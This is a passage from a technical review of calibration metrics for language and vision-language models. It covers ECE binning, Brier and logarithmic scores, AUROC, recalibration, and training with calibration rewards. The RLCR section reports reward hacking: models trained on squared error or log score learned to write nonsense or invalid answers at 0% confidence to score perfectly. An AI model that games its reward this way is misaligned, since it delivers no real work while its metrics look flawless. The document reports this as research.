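Wide bins create the opposite problem, because errors inside a bin can cancel. The model described earlier states 0.9 and 0.3 equally often and is right 60% of the time either way. Its ECE is 0 with one bin and 0.30 with ten. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it, by the same argument as in the proof above. A researcher can therefore make a model look better calibrated by using fewer bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that papers rarely justify their choice.

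For stated confidence, the number of bins matters less once the bins are narrow. If a model uses only multiples of 5%, thirty equal-width bins already give each value its own bin, so adding more does not change the expected calibration error.

Pooling different tests can hide errors, just as a wide bin can. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and gets 95% right on an easy test and 65% on a hard one of the same length. Its ECE is 0.15 on each test but 0 on the two combined. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026), a study of tissue images from several medical centres, avoids this by computing calibration separately for each held-out part of the data and averaging the results.

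Equal-width binning often leaves most bins nearly empty. In Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's study, nearly all the confidence values on the word problems were between 90% and 100%, so nine of the ten bins held almost no data. Empty bins don't distort the formula, but reporting ten bins then suggests a much finer comparison than the data provide.

One remedy is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. The oral cancer study uses fifteen. These bins work well for continuous scores but poorly for stated confidence, because they can separate answers with the same value. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence and gets 18 right, and the program splits them into two bins of ten. If each bin has one wrong answer, ECE is 0. If both wrong answers are in the same bin, the accuracies are 100% and 80%, and ECE is 0.10. The difference depends only on the order of the answers in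 the file.

Giving each distinct stated value its own bin is usually the better choice. It follows the definition of calibration directly, requires no choice of bin edges, and keeps errors at different values from cancelling out. No other grouping that keeps identical values together can give a higher ECE. For the invented answers, this method gives an ECE of 0.28.

Giving each confidence value its own bin is unreliable when a model outputs many different values, including precise ones such as 87.3%, because the accuracy of a bin with one answer is nearly all noise. A researcher can merge rare values with their neighbors, but should choose the merging rule before looking at the results.

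### Estimators without fixed bins

Other estimators avoid bins altogether. Kim and Kang compare three with ordinary ECE:

- The kernel estimator computes an accuracy for each stated value from all the answers, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. It then averages the absolute differences between these accuracies and the stated values. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off, and here it is 0.05.
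- Smooth ECE is similar, but it also spreads the answers themselves along the confidence scale, so a cluster at 90% becomes a hump around 90%. Kim and Kang use a simplified version of a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator puts the answers in order of confidence and keeps a running total of correctness label minus confidence. It takes the largest absolute value that the total reaches and divides it by $N$.

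The Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator is easy to compute by hand. For the invented answers, the running total is −1.2 after the answers at 0.60, −1.8 after those at 0.80, −1.6 after those at 0.90 and −2.4 at the end. The largest absolute value is 2.4, which gives an estimate of 0.24. Ties can change this estimate too. If the program checks the total after every answer, and the wrong answer at 0.95 comes before the right ones, the total reaches −2.55 and the estimate rises to 0.255.

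Kernel and smooth estimators have no bin edges, but they do have a bandwidth. A wide bandwidth, like a wide bin, averages out errors of opposite sign, while a narrow one makes the estimate noisier.

The oral cancer study also reports a calibration slope, $k$, which comes from fitting a curve to the graded answers:

$$P(Y = 1) = \sigma\big(a + k \cdot \text{logit}(c)\big), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

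Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept $a$ of 0. A slope below 1 means the confidence values are too extreme. The method suits stated confidence less well because 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher first has to replace them with values such as 1% and 99%. If a model often states 100%, the choice of replacement values can change the slope considerably.

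### Direction and large errors

ECE has no sign, so the same value can mean overconfidence or underconfidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro introduced net calibration error to show the direction:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b)$$

Negative values mean overconfidence. The formula printed in their paper divides by the number of bins instead of the number of answers, but their results match the version here. As proved above, this sum always equals accuracy minus mean confidence, so a researcher can compute it without bins.

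Comparing ECE with net calibration error shows whether all the errors go in the same direction. When Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked GPT-3.5 whether sentences were positive or negative, its mean confidence was 76.9% and its accuracy was 77.0%. Net calibration error was almost zero, but ECE was 3.6%, so overconfidence in some bins was offsetting underconfidence in others. The comparison can also reveal mistakes, because ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of net calibration error. For GPT-4 at labeling names in text, the paper gives an ECE of 2.53% and a net calibration error of −2.58%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, although the discrepancy is tiny.

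Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b)^2}$$

*Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (2025) describes ordinary calibration error as an $L_1$ distance, an average of absolute differences. The root-mean-square version (RMSCE) is the corresponding $L_2$ distance and gives large gaps more weight. With the same bins, RMSCE is never lower than ECE, so comparing one model's RMSCE with another's ECE is unfair to the first model. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues found it very sensitive to the choice of bins and less suitable for small test sets.

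Here is what these measures give for the same ten answers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE, one bin for everything | 0.24 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, 0.90 and 0.95 together | 0.24 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, 0.90 and 0.95 apart | 0.28 |
| ECE, one bin per stated value | 0.28 |
| ECE, five equal-mass bins | 0.30 |
| Kernel estimator, bandwidth 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator | 0.24 |
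| Root-mean-square calibration error, one bin per stated value | 0.33 |
| Maximum calibration error, one bin per stated value | 0.60 |
| Net calibration error | −0.24 |

### How much the estimator matters in practice

Kim and Kang measured how much the choice of estimator affects a comparison between stated and token confidence. For five models on four sets of text questions, they computed the difference between the ECEs of the two kinds of confidence, which averaged 0.304 in absolute value. Replacing ten-bin ECE with another estimator changed this difference by an average of 0.005 for the kernel estimator, 0.015 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and 0.027 for smooth ECE. The largest change for any model and dataset was 0.092. Their main result also held with every number of bins they tried, from 5 to 50.

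The choice of estimator is therefore unlikely to change which score looks better when the differences are this large. This is expected when confidence is far from accuracy, because if a model is overconfident at every value it states, binned ECE and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimator both equal mean confidence minus accuracy.

The result is less reassuring for models that are close to calibrated, because a change of 0.027 could reverse the order of two models with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.05. Kim and Kang also had 734 to 1,155 answers for each model and dataset, enough to keep sampling noise low, but many tests with images are much smaller. They measured changes in the difference between two ECEs. If an estimator raised both by 0.05, the difference would stay the same, so the study doesn't show that the individual ECEs are accurate to within 0.027.

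### What to publish with an ECE

ECE is hard to interpret without accuracy and mean confidence. Comparing those two values shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, and how much of the ECE comes from that overall difference. The report should also state the binning rule, including which bin gets confidence values that fall on an edge.

The reliability diagram and its histogram of stated values should appear beside the ECE. For the diagram's error bars, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro use a common approximation whose intervals have zero width when the answers in a bin are all right or all wrong. In the example, both answers at 0.90 are right, so this approximation would put their accuracy at 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples, runs from 34% to 100%.

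The ECE also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws $N$ answers at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ECE. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two confidence scores for the same answers, Kim and Kang compute both ECEs on each of 10,000 resamples and take an interval for the difference. When several questions use the same image, resampling images is safer than resampling answers, because errors on the same image tend to occur together.

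Because ECE is never negative and resampling adds noise, its bootstrap interval can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. An interval for accuracy minus mean confidence doesn't have this problem, so it is worth reporting too.

ECE estimates from small test sets are imprecise, so they need confidence intervals. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro report an ECE of 11.3% for GPT-4V on a set of 39 photographs. The model's accuracy was 51%, and the 95% interval for accuracy alone runs from about 36% to 67%, so the sample is too small to support reporting ECE to a tenth of a percentage point.

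For stated confidence, most of this can be replaced by a small table that lists each value the model stated, how many answers it gave with that value, and how many of those were right. Most models use few enough values that the table fits on half a page, and readers can use it to draw the reliability diagram and recompute the ECE with any bins.

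## The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the correctness label $y_i$ for each answer, squares it, and averages the squares over all $N$ answers:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always states 100% confidence and is always wrong scores 1. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 regardless of its accuracy, so any score above 0.25 is worse than that baseline.

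For the ten invented answers, the calculation runs as follows.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 × 0.0025 | 1 × 0.9025 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 2 × 0.01 | none | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 1 × 0.04 | 1 × 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | none | 2 × 0.36 | 0.72 |

The sum is 2.33, so the Brier score is 0.233. The four wrong answers account for 97% of it, and the wrong answer at 0.95 alone accounts for 39%.

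The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that existing ways of grading forecasts gave forecasters a reason to predict something other than what they expected. He wanted a score that nobody could improve by doing so, and wrote that a forecaster who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". His formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes (rain and no rain) it gives twice the modern score. The ten real rain forecasts in his example score 0.19 by his formula and 0.095 by the modern one.

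Suppose the invented model had stated 0.60 for all ten answers. Its ECE would be 0 instead of 0.28, but its Brier score would be 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, slightly worse than 0.233. With ten answers, this 0.007 difference in Brier score is far too small to support a conclusion about a real model (its standard error is about 0.075), but the reason the two measures rank the sets of confidences differently also applies to large tests.

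### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$. The expected squared error is

$$\begin{aligned}
E &= p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 \\
&= c^2 - 2pc + p \\
&= (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}$$

The model's choice of $c$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise. The model therefore gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Any single answer is either right or wrong, so $p$ means the chance of being right given the model's information.

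ECE can be 0 even when a model doesn't state the chance that each answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers each have a 0.9 chance of being right and the other half each have a 0.3 chance. On a very large test, its ECE is 0 if it states those chances, but also if it states 0.6 for every answer. Its Brier score is 0.15 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

On small tests, ECE can even favor the dishonest number. With only one answer, ECE is just the distance between the stated confidence and the label. If the answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected ECE is

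$$0.6(1-c) + 0.4c = 0.6 - 0.2c.$$

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a single question correctly, its calibration error averages 0.48 when it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 when it reports 100%. Overstating confidence in this way also lowers the error in a larger test if each answer has its own bin.

### Miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show where the two measures part ways. His derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one that compares three sets of numbers for the same answers:

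- the confidence values the model stated;
- recalibrated values, which replace each stated value by the share of right answers among those that got it;
- the base rate, which is the model's overall accuracy, stated for every answer.

Adding and subtracting the same scores gives

$$B_{\text{stated}} = (B_{\text{stated}} - B_{\text{recal}}) - (B_{\text{base}} - B_{\text{recal}}) + B_{\text{base}}.$$

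The identity from the proof above turns these differences into squared distances. If a share $a_k$ of the answers in group $k$ is right and they all get the number $c$, their mean squared error is $(c-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. The recalibrated values have $c = a_k$, which leaves only the second part, and that part cancels in both subtractions. Writing $c_k$ for the value stated in group $k$ and $a$ for overall accuracy,

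$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, computed with one bin per stated confidence value. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a lower value is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between stated values. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

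| Stated confidence | Share right | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.4 × 0.20² = 0.016 | 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002 | 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.032 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018 | 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.072 | 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.072 |
| Total | | 0.108 | 0.115 |

Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, so the invented model's Brier score is 0.108 − 0.115 + 0.240 = 0.233. A constant confidence of 0.60 has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score is 0.240. The invented model is badly calibrated, but it scores slightly better than the constant because its resolution (0.115) is larger than its miscalibration (0.108). ECE does not measure resolution, so it does not reflect this advantage.

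Zhu and Ebert explain that, for weather forecasts, a statistical correction can always remove miscalibration but cannot improve resolution. Recalibrating the ten answers would lower their Brier score to 0.240 − 0.115 = 0.125.

That figure is too optimistic because the correction is fitted and evaluated on the same ten labels. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the decomposition generally overstates what recalibration could achieve. In this example, resolution would still average 0.08 if the ten labels were shuffled at random among the answers. A perfectly calibrated model that stated these confidences would have an average miscalibration of 0.054, half the value in the table. The Brier score itself doesn't have this bias, because it is an average over answers, and an ordinary standard error describes its noise.

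The three terms add up to the Brier score exactly only when each group contains a single stated value. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning different values together adds two terms, one for the spread of the forecasts within each bin and one for how that spread relates to the outcomes. For their sea temperature forecasts, the usual three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins. If the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin, the three terms for the invented model add up to 0.229 instead of 0.233.

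### Comparing scores across tests and models

Because the uncertainty term depends on accuracy, a raw Brier score reflects the difficulty of a test as much as the quality of the confidence. A model that gets 97% of an easy test right and always states 100% confidence scores 0.03. On a test where it gets half the answers right, it would need very good discrimination to score close to 0.03.

Weather forecasters avoid part of this problem when they forecast the same events. The problem remains for language models given the same test, because each model's confidence is about its own answers. A more accurate model gets a lower uncertainty term, and so usually a lower Brier score, even if it is no better at estimating whether its answers are correct.

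A skill score corrects for this by comparing the Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{miscalibration}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, the constant forecast scores 0, and any forecast worse than the constant scores below 0. The ten invented answers have a skill score of 1 − 0.233/0.240 = 0.03.

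Wang and colleagues report Brier scores on text-only questions for the prompts described earlier, which asked for either one number or a probability for every answer. The skill scores below are approximate and come from their average accuracy and Brier score on multiple-choice questions. Computing the base rate separately for each of the three datasets would make the skill scores somewhat lower.

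| Model | One number: Brier | One number: skill | Every answer: Brier | Every answer: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | −0.71 | 0.247 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | −0.40 | 0.199 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | −0.18 | 0.178 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | −0.30 | 0.163 | 0.20 |

When the models gave their confidence as one number, all four would have scored better by stating 50% every time. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same Brier score in that format, but GPT-4.1 was more accurate, so its confidence did worse relative to always stating its own overall accuracy. The second format halved Qwen3-4B's ECE, but the model's Brier score only matched that of a constant forecast.

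The base rate is not always the right comparison. A constant forecast of the base rate has an advantage over the model because nobody knows the model's accuracy on a test before grading it, as Brier pointed out for the frequency of rain. The base rate can also be too easy to beat, and Siegert recommends comparing with the best fallback forecast that is readily available. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. If it states 0.95 on every easy question and 0.65 on every hard one, it earns a skill of 0.14 without checking any of its answers. Using each half's accuracy as the reference would bring the skill to 0.

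### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is also proper. It is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, averaged over answers, and again lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer scores 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinity at 100%, compared with 0.90, 0.98 and 1 under the Brier score.

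On the ten invented answers, the model's logarithmic score is 0.703, while a constant confidence of 0.60 scores 0.673. The constant therefore does better, although it did worse under the Brier score. Both rules are proper, so the true probabilities have the best expected score under each, but the two rules can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. The one wrong answer given at 0.95 confidence contributes 43% of the model's logarithmic score, which is enough to change the order.

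The logarithmic score's infinite penalty is impractical for stated confidence because models sometimes state 100% and are wrong. As with the calibration slope, a researcher has to replace 100% with a lower value, and the penalty for a wrong answer depends on that choice. It is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The Brier score, by contrast, barely distinguishes a 1% chance of error from a 0.01% chance, which matters if a system will act on millions of answers.

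### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule can also be a training signal. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

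Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error from this reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

If an answer has chance $p$ of being right, the identity from the propriety proof gives the expected reward:

$$E[R] = p - \big[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Whichever answer the model gives, it scores highest on average by stating $c = p$, which earns $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right can earn 0.64 and one with a 30% chance only 0.09. The model therefore maximizes its average score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's $p$ as its confidence.

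The first term is essential. With the squared error alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can then earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. This happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone and applied the training to its whole reply. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

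The logarithmic score can fail in the same way even with the reward for correctness, because its penalties are unbounded. With equal weights, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The honest attempt earns more only if its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options, in which the model saw at most five earlier draws and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse in this way and did only slightly worse than the Brier version.

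In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often lack information. These are the results on HotpotQA questions that kept all the needed paragraphs.

| Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
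|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Both scores in the first row are 0.37 because a model that always states 100% has a Brier score and an ECE equal to its error rate, which here is 37%. RLCR almost eliminated the miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. The gain in information was more modest. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.235, so RLCR's skill is about 0.1. On six sets of questions outside the training data, average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so much of the miscalibration remained. Xiao and colleagues extend the reward to images in *VL-Calibration*.

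Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score one step earlier, to the probabilities of the tokens that could express the confidence. When the model is about to write its number, it assigns a probability $q_i$ to each value $i$ from 0 to 100. The loss is the squared error averaged over all of them:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to stating 95% confidence and 0.2 to stating 80%, and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.9025 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.85. The expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the confidence value closest to the true chance of being right, so a model with a two-thirds chance should put all of it on 67%. Unlike RLCR, this loss does not train the model to answer better, but it needs less compute. It covers every possible confidence value at once, so training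 needs only one sampled answer per question, and 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics cards were enough.

With Llama-3.1-8B, again text-only, ConfTuner lowered ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five datasets. AUROC on HotpotQA rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, so most of the improvement there, too, was in calibration. Li and colleagues trained on a version of the Brier score, but they measure their results by ECE and AUROC and do not report final Brier scores.

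### Brier scores in multimodal studies

Recent text-only studies often report the Brier score alongside ECE and AUROC. Examples include Terranova and colleagues, *CALIBER* (2026), which compares confidence stated before and after reasoning, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Some major multimodal studies omit it. Xiao and colleagues train with a Brier-style reward but evaluate vision-language models by accuracy, AUROC and ECE. Yang and colleagues use AUROC, ECE and their own measures of whether confidence depends on the model's reasoning.

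A reader generally cannot calculate a Brier score from accuracy, ECE and AUROC, but can estimate it when a model states nearly the same confidence $c$ every time. The score is then close to $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. If GPT-4.1 stated about 96% on every question, as Xuan and colleagues' results suggest, its Brier score would be about 0.54 on the set where its accuracy was 0.41 and about 0.23 on the set where its accuracy was 0.75.

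## AUROC and the ranking of answers by confidence

AUROC measures discrimination and nothing else. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random from the same test. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half. For a test with $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the right answer is higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_+ \, n_-}.$$

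Six of the ten invented answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs.

| Confidence of the wrong answer | Right answers above it | Right answers level with it | Right answers below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 3 |

AUROC is therefore (17 + 2)/24 = 19/24, or 0.79.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher accepts only answers at or above a confidence threshold, then lowers the threshold step by step. The horizontal axis shows the share of wrong answers accepted at each threshold, and the vertical axis shows the share of right answers accepted. A threshold of 0.90 admits one of the invented model's four wrong answers and five of its six right ones, which gives the point (0.25, 0.83). When straight lines join the points,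 the area under the curve is again 19/24.

With ten answers, the standard error of this AUROC is about 0.15, so the true value could easily be near 0.5. In larger tests, precision depends mostly on the number of correct answers or the number of incorrect answers, whichever is smaller. If a model gets 485 of 500 questions right and its true AUROC is 0.70, the 95% interval is roughly 0.59 to 0.81 because there are only 15 mistakes.

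### Ties and scores below 0.5

The AUROC formula in an appendix by Wang and colleagues counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence. On the ten answers, it gives 17/24 = 0.71 instead of 0.79. Common software counts each tie as half, so the paper's published scores may not follow this formula, but anyone who implements it as printed will get lower scores.

The gap widens when a model uses only a few round numbers. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and 90% for the rest. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 32% of pairs and the lower in 12%, and the other 56% are ties. AUROC is 0.60 if ties count as half, which is slightly better than chance, but 0.32 if only strict wins count, which appears worse than chance.

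If a model gives every answer the same confidence, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 under the usual rule and 0 under the strict one. This happened in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which measured confidence partly by how often a model repeats its answer over 20 attempts. On yes-or-no questions from one medical dataset, the largest Qwen3-VL model tested had a mean confidence of 1.000 by this measure and an AUROC of 0.500.

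Random confidence scores would get an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a lower AUROC means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. Dang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.36 for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConBench, a test of whether models answer consistently. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.64, so the stated confidence did contain some information. But the same model scored 0.69 on science questions and 0.72 on MMMU-Pro, and reversing the ranking would have lowered both scores. A user would need graded answers to similar questions to know whether higher confidence makes an answer more or less likely to be right.

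### Platt scaling and other rescalings

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Applying a strictly increasing function to all of them preserves that order, including ties, so AUROC stays the same even if the rescaling makes the values accurate as probabilities.

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is a common correction of this kind. It passes each confidence through a logistic curve,

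$$\text{recalibrated confidence} = \sigma(kc + m),$$

and chooses $k$ and $m$ to give the best logarithmic score on a set of graded answers. Some versions use the log-odds of $c$ in place of $c$. The curve is strictly increasing as long as $k$ is positive. If the graded answers show that higher confidence goes with more errors, $k$ comes out negative, and the correction reverses the ranking.

For the ten invented answers, the best-fitting curve is $\sigma(13.53c - 11.00)$. The table compares it with isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases, and histogram binning (described earlier), which here uses one bin per stated value.

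| | As stated | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Second value | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Third value | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lowest value | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The zeros in the ECE row mean little, because these methods were fitted and evaluated on the same ten labels. The AUROC row is more instructive because it shows how the methods can change the ranking of answers. Isotonic regression can merge neighboring confidence values, and histogram binning can even swap their order, as it does with 0.95 and 0.90. Both changes raise AUROC here, but the swap depends on a single wrong answer. On new data, such changes are as likely to lower AUROC as to raise it. When Byun and colleagues tested histogram binning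 on held-out questions, it lowered the AUROC of stated confidence in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Dang and colleagues end their method with a simpler correction. They add the same constant to the log-odds of every confidence, choosing the constant so that mean confidence equals accuracy. This removes overall overconfidence without changing the ranking.

### Recalibration on medical images

Byun and colleagues tested recalibration on eight vision-language models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families. The 670 yes-or-no questions and 1,342 open ones came from three medical image datasets (VQA-RAD, the English part of SLAKE, and VQA-Med-2019). The researchers split the questions into five parts and always tested the recalibration on questions they had not used to fit it.

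For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. Asking the models for three guesses lowered ECE on open questions only to 0.356. Recalibration worked better here, but unlike prompting, it needs graded answers.

Platt scaling did not change AUROC. On yes-or-no questions, it lowered the ECE of the smallest Qwen3-VL model from 0.200 to 0.005, which is almost perfect, but the model's AUROC was still 0.56. The corrected confidence scores reflected the model's overall accuracy but were nearly useless for finding its mistakes.

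To improve the ranking, the researchers added information that the stated number did not contain. They used VASE, a method for detecting answers that have no basis in the image. VASE collects ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy that keeps the medical content. It groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets, and computes an entropy score $h$ that is higher when the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The extended formula is

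$$\text{recalibrated confidence} = \sigma(kc + bh + m).$$

Two answers with 95% confidence can now get different scores, and a doubtful answer at 95% can rank below a better-supported one at 85%. As hoped, the weight on confidence was never negative in any of the 160 fits, and the weight on the hallucination score was never positive.

These are averages over all eight models for stated confidence.

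| | Yes-or-no: ECE | Yes-or-no: AUROC | Open: ECE | Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Platt scaling | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Platt scaling with hallucination score | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

The hallucination score improved both calibration and ranking over the raw numbers, but only ranking over ordinary Platt scaling. The slightly higher ECE in the last row may not mean that calibration got worse, because the combined scores take many more values than the stated ones and so fill more bins, which raises ECE in a small test. With equal-mass bins, the combined method had marginally lower ECE on open questions.

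The equal-mass measure also stayed at about 0.10 after every correction, possibly because each test part held only 134 yes-or-no questions. With so few questions, even perfectly calibrated confidence would have scored about 0.1 if the researchers used ten bins.

VASE improves AUROC but requires 20 extra answers per question. Much of the gain may come from repeated sampling, because agreement among 20 sampled answers, with the most common answer graded, had an average AUROC of 0.70 on the open questions without any stated confidence or hallucination score. VASE helped less on yes-or-no questions, where adding the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better for two of the three mid-sized models.

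The grader's mistakes also carry over into recalibration. A human expert checked 125 of the grading model's decisions on open answers, in a sample that deliberately included every disputed case. The model had rejected 19 of the 77 answers that the expert accepted, and accepted 6 of the 48 that the expert rejected. Platt scaling fitted on the grader's labels predicts whether the grader will accept an answer, so if the grader wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts, the corrected confidence will be somewhat too low.

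### Choosing which answers to keep

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user normally picks one. A risk–coverage curve shows, for each threshold, the share of questions on which the user accepts the model's answer (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (risk). The curve for the invented model has four points.

| Accept answers at or above | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 1 in 4 |
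| 0.90 | 60% | 1 in 6 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 2 in 8 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 4 in 10 |

Accepting only answers with confidence of 0.90 or above cuts the error rate from 40% to 17% but leaves four questions unanswered. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increases the error rate, because the most confident group contains a mistake and the next group does not. The AUROC of 0.79 does not show this increase.

The area under the risk–coverage curve is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. With ties broken at random, it is 0.26 for the ten answers. A random ranking would average 0.40 and a perfect one 0.11. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a model that is wrong 3% of the time scores about 0.03 even with random confidence, far better than the invented model. Because the area depends only on the order of the answers and which ones are correct, Dang and colleagues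 can't be right to describe it as highly sensitive to calibration. They themselves point out that their order-preserving shift leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged.

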